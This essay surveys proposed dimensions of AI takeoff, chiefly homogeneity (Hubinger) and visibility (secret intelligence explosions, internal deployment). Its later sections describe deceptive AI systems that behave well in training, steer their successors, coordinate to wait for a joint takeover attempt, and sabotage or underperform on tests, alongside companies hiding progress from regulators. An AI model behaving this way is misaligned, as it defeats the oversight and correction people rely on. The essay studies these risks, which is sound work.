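# Homogeneity, visibility and other proposed extra dimensions of AI takeoff

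## What continuity, speed and locality describe, and what they leave out

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, together with the changes in the world that follow. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI debate how this period will unfold because that affects who will have time to react and whether anyone can still correct an early mistake. There is no agreed test for when it begins or ends. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes "take off" as something like going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and acknowledges that the criteria for whether it has happened are generally ambiguous.

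Most accounts describe a takeoff by its continuity, speed and locality. Continuity is whether progress follows its earlier trend or jumps well above it. Progress is continuous if each year's best system beats the last by about the usual margin, and discontinuous if a single release reaches a level that the trend would have reached twenty years later. Speed is how much calendar time passes between two stated milestones, such as the first AI that can do a scientist's job and the first that makes human scientists obsolete. Locality is whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest. The takeoff would be local, or unipolar, if one company's system could outdo everyone else's combined, and global, or multipolar, if a dozen firms were within a few months of one another.

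Since about 2020, several writers have proposed further dimensions, including how similar the AI systems are to one another and how much of them outsiders can see. Readers need a few machine learning terms and some history of the older vocabulary to judge these proposals.

### Terms from machine learning

The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers use an enormous body of text to adjust the weights until the network predicts the next fragment of text well. In fine-tuning, they train the same weights further, on more selective examples or with rewards for good answers, which gives the model the skills and manner they want.

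Anyone who has the file containing a trained model's weights can run many copies of the model. Every copy starts with the same abilities and faults, although copies given different instructions will behave differently. The holder can also fine-tune the weights to make a variant, so two products with different names may share most of their training.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. It is separate from ability. For example, a very capable programming system might have learned to write code that passes the tests when its developers wanted code that works.

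An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in capability driven by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. A takeoff can happen without an intelligence explosion, but many people who expect a fast takeoff expect an intelligence explosion to cause it.

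### One project or many

The first long public argument about takeoff was mainly about locality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson had this argument on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated live in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong's page on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Yudkowsky expected what was called "foom", in which one system improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and soon outstrips the world's ability to control it. Hanson tried to state this case fairly in *AI Go Foom* (2008). In his summary, a machine can rewrite all of its own code, which a human brain cannot do. It grows slowly while it is dumb and faster as it gets smarter. The system with the faster growth rate eventually wins, however far behind it starts, so a single computer might go within days from below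 human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky did not quite accept this summary. In his own version, self-improvement fizzles out below a certain threshold and runs away above it.

Hanson doubted that projects would ever become so unequal. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he was criticizing, in which a single AI and a small supporting team, with tiny resources by global standards, find one big innovation in software architecture and race ahead. Hanson expected improvement to come from the whole economy, but still thought that machine intelligence might lead world output to double on a timescale of months.

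Yudkowsky's case rested partly on the differences between AI systems. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008), he observed that nobody buys ready-made "cognitive content" and plugs it into a new AI program. Two programs that learn about apples separately will store what they have learned in incompatible forms, even if they run the same source code, and transfer is much harder between programs of different design. Changes to the code are as hard to transfer as knowledge is. A system's improvements, and the further improvements they lead to, therefore stay within that system, and the system that improves fastest leaves the others behind. He allowed an exception for systems of the same design that their programmers had built to trade with one another.

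### From clock time to trends

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shifted attention to the clock. Bostrom measured takeoff from the point where a system is roughly human-level to the point where it is strongly superintelligent, which he defined as "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days. A moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (Weeks fall between the classes, which suggests how rough he meant them to be.)

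The classes matter because they differ in how much time people have to act. Over decades, governments can respond, and developers can test each somewhat stronger system before they build the next. According to a textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, a slow takeoff also leaves time to adjust a faulty safety method before the systems become much more powerful. Over a few hours, nobody outside the leading project can do much, so Bostrom thought that a fast takeoff made it more important to ask who was in the lead.

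Calendar time is an imperfect measure of this. The post *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring speed by the amount of useful alignment work done between the milestones. If AI made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, a one-month takeoff would contain more than eight years of their work at the present rate. The objection is a good one for technical work, but it applies only to work that AI speeds up, and a parliament that needs a year to pass a law would still need a year.

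By 2020 there were so many terms in use that people who agreed on "slow takeoff" could mean quite different things by it. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) collects about a dozen definitions. Some are about speed, some are about the number of projects, and others are about neither. Eric Drexler, for example, describes many specialised AI services that together do what people imagine a single general system doing.

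Barnett preferred the term continuous takeoff, in which powerful AI arrives on a path "roughly in line with what we would have expected by extrapolating from past progress". He took the idea from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who had defined a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the extrapolated trend. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Grace later explained, in a reply that appears in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, that she usually has in mind one system doing much better than the system before it. She is not very interested in a sudden improvement halfway through a model's training unless the finished model beats its predecessor by an unusual amount.

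A weakness of this definition, which Barnett acknowledged, is that one has to choose which trend to extrapolate. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have called the industrial revolution a discontinuity, whereas someone who sees history as a series of ever faster growth modes might call it a continuation of the trend. Observers of the same AI takeoff could likewise disagree about whether it was continuous.

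Rohin Shah, who was summarising the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, commented that the definitions differed mainly along three axes, which were locality, wall-clock time, and departure from the trend of world output. On the third axis, steady exponential growth means no takeoff, gradually shrinking doubling times mean a continuous takeoff, and a break in the curve means a discontinuous one. Shah's axes become the three dimensions in common use if world output is replaced with progress in AI, though that substitution has consequences of its own.

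Barnett's reduction left out some of the ideas on his original list. One was the "event horizon", a point after which existing models of future progress break down, and with it the possibility that AI progress could come suddenly and without warning. This idea concerns what people can know. Another was Tobias Baumann's suggestion to watch how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a larger share of the world's economic activity, which is a question about the speed of economic change rather than of capability growth. Both ideas resemble dimensions that people later proposed adding.

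### How the three come apart

The most common confusion is between continuity and speed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the difference with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year when it goes from 5 to 15, the only sign is a paper about some benchmark in a third-tier journal. In the year when it goes from 66 to 200, it passes through nearly the whole human range. Progress stays on the same trend throughout, but the AI climbs from 100, the human average, to 200 in about seven and a half months (log 2 / log 3 of a year).

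Yudkowsky had made the point in 2008 with the example of plutonium. If each fission promptly sets off an average of 1.0006 further fissions, neutron output can double in a tenth of a second. The growth is a smooth exponential, but it can give people in the room a fatal dose of radiation before they can react.

The word "slow" has blurred the difference between continuity and speed, because many writers used it for a takeoff without jumps. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to this usage. Under gradual progress, systems short of human level are already useful enough to speed up research, so the later stages may arrive sooner than they would if progress depended on one great breakthrough. A commenter on the post wanted to ask about durations instead of shape, such as the time from AI that triples the output of research staff to AI that makes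 top human scientists obsolete. Those milestones are definite, but the choice of milestones matters, since the same takeoff can count as fast with one pair and moderate with another.

A takeoff could also contain a jump and still be slow. A new method might put one system fifteen years ahead of the trend, followed by forty years of slow progress before anything reaches superintelligence. Locality can also vary independently of speed. Hanson's scenario of an economy that doubles within months is fast but has no dominant project, while a single project that controls the supply of advanced chips might take three decades to pull ahead of its rivals.

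Continuity, speed and locality are separate questions, but their answers are likely to be correlated. If there is a jump in capability, one project presumably makes it first and is alone at the new level for a while. Faster progress also turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. With a six-month lead over its nearest rival, a developer has a system that is about 19 per cent more capable if capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. It would therefore be unfair to require a proposed extra dimension to be more independent of these three than they are of one another.

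### What a further dimension would have to do

A takeoff could stay on trend, take two years, and have five companies level with one another throughout. That description settles continuity, speed and locality, but it leaves open, for example, how similar the companies' AI systems are. The companies may all have fine-tuned the same openly available weights, in which case a fault from pre-training will probably appear in every product at once. If each company instead pre-trained its own network by different methods on different data, a fault in one product is much weaker evidence about the other four.

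Governments may hear of each new system in the week it first runs, or a year later, when half the takeoff is over and the developer has used the system to build its successors. The systems might be running hospitals, warehouses and armies while they improve, or stay inside the five companies and do AI research, so that daily life changes little until the takeoff is nearly over.

These differences seem important, but Hanson complained during the 2008 debate that inventing new abstractions is far too easy. He thought that being able to divide up the world in a certain way counts for nothing, and that an abstraction has to give "useful insight not easily gained via other abstractions". By that standard, a new dimension of takeoff must first be able to vary while continuity, speed and locality stay fixed, and second, the variation must change what happens or what someone ought to do about it.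 The programming language the companies use meets the first demand but not the second. The number of companies near the frontier matters a great deal, but it fails the first demand because it is the same thing as locality.

Yudkowsky had already argued that similarity between AI systems affects locality. When systems are alike, improvements pass more easily from one to another, so it is harder for a leading project to pull ahead. If this were similarity's only effect, anyone who knew the size of the lead would learn nothing more by asking how similar the systems were. Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal to treat similarity as a separate dimension therefore depends on similarity having consequences even when the size of the lead stays the same.

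## The case for describing takeoff by how similar the systems are

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed also describing a takeoff by its homogeneity, meaning how similar the AI systems in use are to one another. A takeoff with a single AI, or many copies of one, is very homogeneous, while a takeoff with many AIs trained in very different ways is heterogeneous. Hubinger thought speed and continuity matter, but less than many other ways takeoffs could differ. He wanted people to argue about homogeneity as they already argued about slow and fast takeoff.

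He cared most about similarity in alignment. Either all the deployed systems will be about equally aligned, or some will be aligned while others are not. (Rohin Shah soon asked "homogeneous in what?", since systems can share an algorithm and differ in other ways.)

Hubinger's main example was a takeoff that is slow, continuous, multipolar and homogeneous. In this scenario, many organisations use AI, the systems improve gradually and nobody pulls ahead, yet all the systems have basically the same structure and alignment. He considered this quite plausible. When someone asked whether the distinction between homogeneous and heterogeneous takeoffs meant anything if there was only one project, he answered that a single organisation could produce many dissimilar systems, which would make the takeoff unipolar and heterogeneous.

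Others have since adopted the term. The textbook from CeSIA lists homogeneity beside speed, continuity and polarity as a factor in takeoff. A forum page titled *Homogeneity* quotes Hubinger's definition under the question of whether transformative AI systems will be "trained/created all in the same way". That question is narrower than his proposal, because systems could be trained the same way and still differ in alignment. Hubinger therefore needs reasons to think that systems built alike will also be similarly aligned.

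### Why the systems might be alike

Hubinger expected that training the first advanced AI would take far more computing power than running it, so a developer that could afford to train the system could also afford to run many copies. Suppose training costs a billion dollars and adapting the finished model to a new job costs a hundred thousand. Adapting that model to fifty jobs would cost five million dollars, while training fifty models from scratch would cost fifty billion. Hubinger thought this would hold even in Eric Drexler's world of specialised AI services, because developers would make most new services by fine-tuning existing ones.

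Other organisations would face the same costs, so most would find it much cheaper to buy or license a copy of the first advanced AI than to train a rival. Hubinger allowed for exceptions, such as a government that sees depending on another state's AI as a security risk. But he expected these competitors to build their systems in almost exactly the same way as the first developer. A failed training run would be very expensive, so it would be safer to repeat what has already worked. Even an organisation that did not mind the risk would work from the same earlier research.

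Theft would also make systems more alike. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, called it "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American model. A government that did so would have an exact copy of its rival's system.

The argument from cost has two difficulties. One commenter on Hubinger's proposal thought that once the first system had shown that it could work, someone was bound to train a second from scratch, however expensive that was. If so, similarity depends mostly on imitation, and imitation may be selective. Another asked whether a competitor might skimp on alignment if the first developer had paid for it separately and the system could do its everyday work without it. Hubinger replied that anyone who builds an AI system will want it aligned, and that the easiest and safest way to align it is to copy the method others have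 used.

This reply is weaker than the argument from cost. A competitor that fails to copy some of the methods needed for capability finds out quickly, because its system performs badly, but it may not find out if it has missed some of the methods needed for alignment. The first developer might also have kept those alignment methods secret. Copying would preserve alignment most reliably if the competitor copied the weights themselves.

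Hubinger also expected similarity to persist from one generation to the next. If the first advanced AI is competent at alignment research and its developers use it to help build a successor, the successor should have similar alignment properties. If they don't use it, they will probably still build the successor with similar techniques. Alignment properties carry over most directly when the developers make the new system by fine-tuning the old one.

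Misalignment could pass down in the same way. A deceptive system that helped to build its successor could steer the successor towards its own goals. Hubinger also expected similar faults in networks that developers train separately, provided that the basic training process is the same. Training tends to favour certain solutions, such as simpler ones, so if a simple stand-in for the intended goal scores well, many training runs may arrive at it. For example, several programming systems might independently learn to write code that merely passes the tests.

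Someone in the discussion guessed instead that this kind of failure produces more or less random goals, so two misaligned systems would be unlikely to share them. Hubinger thought the goals might look random to people but would not vary much between training runs. The disagreement matters only where developers train separate networks, since exact copies have the same goals, except for goals that refer to the copy itself, such as its own survival.

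Hubinger's last reason concerns reckless developers. The cost of building a match for the first advanced AI will eventually fall until smaller organisations, some of them less careful, can afford it. By then, he expected, the leading systems would be far more capable, so a reckless newcomer's system would be comparatively weak and probably would not threaten humanity's survival. The newcomers' systems may still be quite unlike the rest, so this is a reason to ignore some differences between systems. The argument also depends on stronger systems being able to contain weaker ones. That seems reasonable for a contest over money or territory, but less so for an engineered pathogen, which might do enormous harm before anyone could stop it.

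### The convergence of rival designs

A commenter drew a different argument for similarity from the history of technology. Flying machines can be balloons, zeppelins, helicopters or rockets, among other things, but in any one period those that compete at the same job tend to look alike. In the First World War almost all military aeroplanes were biplanes, mostly with cloth over a light frame. In the Second World War the main fighters were monoplanes with metal skins and more powerful engines. The German Me 109, the British Spitfire and the Japanese Zero were very similar, though each had advantages that mattered a great deal to its pilots.

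The commenter's explanation was that two very different designs are rarely almost equal in a fight, and that people soon abandon the worse one. Very different designs therefore meet mainly when two societies first come into contact, as when European armies invaded distant lands. On this view, a Chinese and an American system might differ in their data, or one might have 50% more parameters than the other, but these differences would be minor for Hubinger's argument.

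Another participant pointed to the Manhattan Project as a counterexample. It developed two types of atomic bomb at once because nobody was sure which would work better. Both worked, and the United States dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima and an implosion bomb on Nagasaki. This suggests that designs may stay different while a technology is new and its builders are hedging, which could well describe the beginning of a takeoff.

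The argument also depends on the choice of comparison, since fighter planes resemble each other far more than vehicles in general do. The commenter replied that rival factions will each need AI for persuasion, science, engineering and so on, and so will end up with similar collections of systems, much as the armed forces of Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union all had fighters and trucks. But this only makes the factions similar to each other. The systems within each faction could still differ as much as a Soviet truck did from a Soviet fighter. Developers might, for example, succeed in aligning chatbots but fail with systems that learn by trial and error to maximise a company's profits. Every faction would then have the same mixture of aligned and misaligned AI, a situation Hubinger considers unlikely.

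Competition also selects for traits that visibly affect performance. An air force notices when its planes are slower than the enemy's, but a company might use a misaligned AI system for years if the system did its work well. So the history of aircraft is stronger evidence that AI systems will have similar architectures and training methods than that they will have similar alignment.

### What Hubinger thought would follow

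But if Hubinger is right and the systems are all aligned to about the same degree, aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist at the same time. There is then little reason to worry that people with aligned AIs will lose a war to a coalition of misaligned ones.

Homogeneity bears on what alignment researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with aligned AI could keep their share of influence by copying whatever strategy a misaligned AI might use to gain it. The assumption could fail if misaligned systems had some advantage that the others could not copy. In a homogeneous takeoff, aligned and misaligned systems would hardly ever compete, because if one system were misaligned, the others probably would be too. For the same reason, nobody could rely on aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones in check.

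Hubinger also expected the systems to cooperate easily, since they would have similar structures or even nearly the same weights. He therefore thought catastrophes from failed coordination or bargaining between AIs were relatively unlikely. He worried most about negotiation between a misaligned AI and people with an aligned one, which homogeneity rules out because the two would not coexist. People with different interests could still bargain against one another through their aligned AIs, but he thought this less dangerous because he did not expect humans to carry out extreme threats as readily as a misaligned AI might.

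If the systems are misaligned, easy cooperation becomes a danger. Hubinger was concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. A deceptive system working alone might have to act too early, because its developer may be about to replace it with a model that has different goals, or another deceptive system may move first. That attempt could fail and alert everyone. But if all the systems share the same goals, none loses much by being replaced, so they can wait until a joint attempt would leave people unable to recover.

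Hubinger therefore thought a warning shot for deception was unlikely. He counted only a deployed model causing obvious harm in the real world as a warning shot, not deception that researchers find in the laboratory. Critics have objected strongly to both this conclusion and the one about easy cooperation.

Finally, Hubinger concluded that aligning the first advanced system is critical. If its alignment largely determines the alignment of everything that comes later, developers cannot count on correcting mistakes afterwards. He argued that this could be good advice even in a slow and continuous takeoff, although people usually give it because they expect a fast or discontinuous one. Governments might have ten years to react, but the advanced systems in use during that time could still be descendants of the same faulty one.

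If progress is gradual, it is harder to say which system is the first advanced one. A commenter suggested that alignment becomes more fixed as systems become more advanced, so having aligned systems matters increasingly as the end of the transition approaches. On this view, most of Hubinger's conclusion still holds, but developers have time to learn from weaker systems. Shah also objected that if people can use feedback to correct faults, successive systems should become less alike in their alignment. Hubinger doubted that people would use feedback well enough, because he thought many organisations would copy an existing approach even after others had shown that it had safety problems, and that deceptive systems would make feedback unreliable.

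### An example with five systems

A small calculation shows how much can depend on similarity alone. Suppose that five companies are equally advanced and that each company's system has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five systems are misaligned is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 0.00001. The chance that none is misaligned is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. The chance that some are misaligned and others are not is therefore about 0.41.

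Now suppose all five companies use copies of one model, so their systems are either all aligned or all misaligned. The probability that all five are misaligned is then 0.1.

In a case between these two, there is a probability of one half that a single draw decides the outcome for all five systems, and otherwise the five outcomes are independent. The chance that all five are misaligned is then half of 0.1 plus half of 0.00001, or about 0.05, and the chance of a mixture is half of 0.41, or about 0.2.

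| Relation between the systems | None misaligned | A mixture | All five misaligned | Expected number misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.00001 | 0.5 |
| Shared draw with probability one half | 0.745 | 0.205 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The expected number of misaligned systems is 0.5 in every row because each system's chance of misalignment stays the same. Similarity changes only the spread of outcomes here, but in practice it might also change the average. Each system's chance of misalignment would fall if everyone copied the most careful developer, and it might rise if they all copied the cheapest model.

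Whether similarity makes the world safer in this example depends on how many misaligned systems it takes to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, the risk is about 41 per cent with independent systems and 10 per cent with copies, so copies are safer. If aligned systems can contain a misaligned minority, so that a catastrophe requires at least three of the five to be misaligned, the risk is about 0.9 per cent with independent systems and still 10 per cent with copies. Someone who fears a single rogue AI and someone who hopes that AIs will police one another could therefore accept all the numbers in the table but disagree about whether the systems should be similar.

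Similarity also affects how much people can learn from a test. Suppose inspectors use a perfectly reliable test and find that the first company's system is misaligned. The chance that the second company's system is also misaligned remains 10 per cent if the systems are independent, but rises to 55 per cent in the intermediate case and 100 per cent if they are copies. If the first system passes, the chance for the second is 10 per cent if the systems are independent, 5 per cent in the intermediate case and zero if they are copies. One thorough inspection is therefore far more useful when the systems are alike, provided it happens before the other four companies come to depend on theirs.

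## The case for describing takeoff by what outsiders can see

Visibility is how much people outside the leading developers can know about current AI capabilities and how fast these are changing, and how soon they can know it. A company could use its best model for months without telling anyone, and inspectors can't inspect a system they don't know exists. Most accounts of takeoff assume that governments, rival companies and the public can watch AI improve, so the question is whether they have time to react.

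Outsiders may not know that a model exists. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Outsiders may know that a model exists but not how capable it is, because they cannot test it themselves and have to rely on what the developer publishes. Even if they know its score on every benchmark, they may not know how much it is speeding up AI research inside the company. That depends on things that no test of the model measures, such as how many copies the company runs and how much computing power it gives them for experiments. A government that knows only how capable the current model is therefore cannot tell how quickly the developer is progressing.

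People may also disbelieve accurate information. If an engineer told the public the truth about a model's abilities and its effect on research, most people might take it for advertising. A duty to disclose helps when information is missing, but people who don't believe the information they have need evidence from someone they trust.

### Why a developer might hide its progress

In *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025), the Effective Altruism Forum user calebp expects AI companies to build systems within a few years that greatly speed up their own research. He thinks a company could then keep the resulting intelligence explosion secret, and might want to, even if no government had imposed military-style security on the project. When he wrote, companies rarely had internal models that were much better than their public ones, so he has to explain why that would change.

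One reason to keep a model private is commercial. Once a model can do the work of an AI researcher, it may be worth more in the company's own laboratory than on the market, and the company can keep selling weaker models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly argues that licence income may come to look small to a company that can expand its research staff from hundreds of people to the equivalent of tens of millions. A public release also lets competitors use the model in their own research. The report mentions Safe Superintelligence, whose stated plan is to make superintelligence its only product, so the public would probably never see the systems that led up to it.

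Secrecy might also keep rivals and governments from interfering. If a company shows that it is in an intelligence explosion, its competitors may race harder. A foreign state may try to steal the model, and could then nearly close the gap if it had enough computing power to run it. The company may also fear that its own government will nationalise it, or slow it down after a public panic about jobs or catastrophe. Even a company that cooperates with its government may end up just as closed to outsiders, because governments tend to keep military projects secret.

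These motives produce different kinds of secrecy. A state-backed project hides from foreign governments and the public while some officials know a great deal, whereas a company that fears nationalisation hides from the officials too. Even with a state-backed project, calebp would be surprised if all the important decision-makers in government were well informed. So anyone who calls a takeoff visible or invisible should specify to whom.

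Visibility could also fall without anyone trying to reduce it. Government testing institutes may not have access to the strongest models for their own work, and would then struggle to keep up with companies that do. Even with access, they might not want to use those models, because a model under test could subtly sabotage the work.

### Whether a company could keep the secret

The obvious objection is that somebody would talk, because building superintelligence would be an enormous project, hundreds of employees would notice research accelerating, and AI companies are not known for keeping secrets well. calebp replies that this assumes a mostly human workforce. He asks readers to imagine a researcher on a secret military project in North Korea who cannot leave the site for years, takes frequent lie-detector tests, and knows that the leadership monitors every conversation and may be inventing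 the news. Such measures make people miserable and unproductive, but they would be easy to apply to AI workers, because a company can record all their inputs and outputs, interrogate them as often as it likes, and erase their memory afterwards.

A few senior scientists might then direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move its junior researchers to other projects instead of dismissing them, since a mass departure would look suspicious. It could use AI to search employees' computer activity for signs of whistleblowing and to keep the most likely whistleblowers off sensitive teams. AI assistants with more information than their users could help each team do its work without revealing the company's overall progress. One reviewer of the post doubted that companies would treat their employees this way or reorganise so quickly. The objection seemed reasonable to calebp but changed his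 view only a little.

The plan depends on the AI workers being trustworthy. As calebp notes, a company can store a system's internal states without understanding them. Stix and colleagues are concerned about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Even if a scheming workforce kept the company's secrets from the public, it would also hide some from the company. The few humans still in charge might know that an intelligence explosion was happening but have a poor idea of what their systems could do.

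Large data centres are harder to hide than conversations. The post includes a satellite image of a site belonging to Stargate, a data centre project, in which a football field takes up a small rectangle in one corner. But companies would do most of the building before the intelligence explosion began, and a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are serving customers or doing research. Stix and colleagues add that an explosion driven by better software might need little extra hardware. An analyst could still notice that a company had far more computing power than its customers seemed to use. To be certain, the analyst would have to know how heavily customers used the public models and how much computing each answer took, and the company could distort the estimate by serving small, efficient models. Outsiders can therefore learn from satellite images roughly how much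 AI work a company could do, but very little about what the work is.

The post concedes two other objections without answering them directly. The first is that companies may need to learn from customers to train powerful models. If so, they would have to keep selling something close to their best, and a company that hid its model would slow its own progress. The second is that foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably find out anyway, which gives governments less reason to insist on a covert project. This second objection seems weaker to me than it first looks, since it removes only one motive for secrecy.

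A company hiding from its own regulators gains as much from secrecy as before, and Chinese intelligence officers would probably not publish what they found.

### How a company might pay for it

Companies currently build in public partly because some founders enjoy it and because a famous product attracts staff and investors. calebp expects founders' preferences to change under pressure, and hiring to matter less once AI does more of the work. Funding a project that isn't built in public is the harder problem. A government could certainly afford one, but it would want some insight into what it was paying for, so he concentrates on private capital.

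His estimate of the cost is very uncertain, ranging from $70 million to $2 trillion. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about $12 billion, and he uses $10 billion to $100 billion as a middle case. Private investors have paid for projects of this size before. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money and the Gorgon gas project in Australia $54 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. The company could also earn money from weaker models, give a few very profitable customers, such as quantitative trading firms, limited access to a stronger one, or use its AI to compete in those industries.

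These comparisons show that private investors have enough money, but not that they would invest it in a project they couldn't see. The backers of the Channel Tunnel knew what they were buying, and OpenAI raised its $40 billion after releasing one of the fastest-growing products in history. A company seeking the same sum for a secret project would have to show its results to some investors, any of whom could leak them. It would be easier to raise the money first, using public products to attract investors, and work in secret afterwards.

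### Whether anyone would believe a whistleblower

An employee who posts online that the intelligence explosion has begun, despite non-disclosure agreements and loyalty to colleagues, still has to convince strangers. The public has heard so many inflated claims about AI that it might dismiss a statement that the company's model can design bioweapons or is massively speeding up research. calebp is a little more hopeful that people would believe reports that the AI has already caused real harm. Formal tests may not settle the matter, because the company could decline to run them or make its model do badly. It could also explain why it hasn't released a new product by claiming that the model still cheats on its tasks and needs more work.

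A commenter on the post pointed out that a company could make this worse by spreading false leaks, so that the public would tire of such stories before a true one appeared. The commenter also thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the model doing research on its own, the results of that research, or a large volume of internal correspondence. This made calebp somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers. He suggested that people who might be in this position should decide in advance what they would need to see, whom they would contact and what evidence that person would find compelling.

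Good evidence may still arrive too late. If the explosion lasts four months, and journalists and officials take three of them to authenticate a set of logs, the public has a month left to act.

His verdict is that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". He argues in the post only that an intelligence explosion may well be secret if one happens soon, not that one will. The verdict is therefore slightly ambiguous, because "somewhat unlikely" may or may not include the chance that no explosion happens. Ozzie Gooen replied that he thought the evidence so far pointed against secrecy, though circumstances could change quickly. He also suggested that if only one or two companies were capable of an intelligence explosion, governments would at least know which companies to watch.

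### Power that accumulates out of sight

Stix and colleagues worry less that the public will be surprised than that somebody will use the period of secrecy to gain power. They define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Outsiders can study a public model by using it, but they can't use an internal one. Depending on the company, the entire staff might have access, or a few teams, or only the chief executive and a handful of others, so most employees could be outsiders too.

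The report calculates how quickly such a company might move. Algorithmic improvements currently let developers reach the same performance with a third as much computing power each year. If AI raised this yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold, the company would make a year's progress at the current rate in six months, because improving ninefold in a year means improving threefold every six months. On an exponential trend, this doubles the rate of progress, although the report calls it a tripling. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, and a year's progress in four months.

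Because the gains come from software, outsiders would see no new construction that might alert them. The company would have a workforce it could copy at will, which never slept and could not strike. Stix and colleagues think such a company could beat human competitors in almost any industry it entered and act faster than regulators could investigate. It might also gain abilities that normally belong to states, such as advanced cyberweapons and sophisticated intelligence analysis.

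They describe two ways this could threaten an elected government. The government might come to depend on the company's AI for advice and critical operations, so that power passed to the company without anyone planning it. Or a small group might plan a coup, since AI systems could do much of the work that traditionally requires many people. In one of the report's scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model and gradually begin to use it for their own ends.

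The argument is more convincing about preparation than about use. A company that began dominating one industry after another would be hard to miss, even if nobody outside knew how good its models were, but a group planning a cyberattack or a coup could stay hidden until it acted. The report also acknowledges that there is little evidence. It found almost no public information about what companies allow their internal systems to do, which is consistent with either careful controls or none.

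They recommend, among other things, that companies write a system card, a document about a model's capabilities and safety tests, before using the model internally, and share the card with cleared employees and the relevant government agencies. This would let some outsiders learn about the model without revealing it to competitors. These outsiders would learn how fast research was going only if the company reported that too.

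### Continuous inside the company, discontinuous outside

Even a company that doesn't want to deceive anyone takes time to test and release its models. Gooen objected that a secret intelligence explosion seemed to require a discontinuous jump in capability. calebp replied that he expected the usefulness of AI to be fairly continuous inside the companies and discontinuous outside them (the reply also appears in *All of calebp's Comments + Replies*). If capabilities accelerate while companies release models about as often as before, each release must contain more progress.

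The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can put numbers on this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, built the index as a single score from nearly 40 benchmarks. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get almost everything right, so the index links easier and harder benchmarks on a common scale. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150. The points mean little by themselves, but Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert a score into the expected result on each benchmark.

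Using data through August 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models that don't do this improved by 6 points a year.

Suppose that capability inside a company rises by a round 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. Suppose also, as an illustrative schedule, that the company releases a model every two months, each one three months after its first internal use. Each release then improves on the one before by 2.5 points. On release day the public model is three months old, so outsiders are 3.75 points behind. Just before the next release it is five months old, and they are 6.25 points behind. If growth tripled and the schedule stayed the same, the improvement per release and both gaps would triple too.

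| Growth inside the company (ECI points a year) | Step at each release | Gap just after a release | Gap just before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (Epoch's latest rate) | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 45 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 18.75 |

The delay is three to five months in every row, but the progress hidden from outsiders is three times as large in the last one. A step of 7.5 points is about the difference between o1, OpenAI's leading model in December 2024, and GPT-5. A gap of 18.75 points is nearly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

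Outsiders would also be slow to notice the change. Suppose that growth triples on the day of a release. The next release, two months later, contains a model from before the acceleration, so it improves by the usual 2.5 points. The one after that, in the fourth month, improves by 5 points. By then the company has gained 15 points internally, a year's progress at the old rate. The 5-point step might not convince anyone, because Epoch's 90 per cent interval for a leading model typically extends about 3 points either side of its score. Outsiders don't see the first full step of 7.5 points until the sixth month.

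Analysts have already had to identify one acceleration in retrospect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares roughly two years of results with the two years before, and dates a 90 per cent increase in the growth rate to April 2024.

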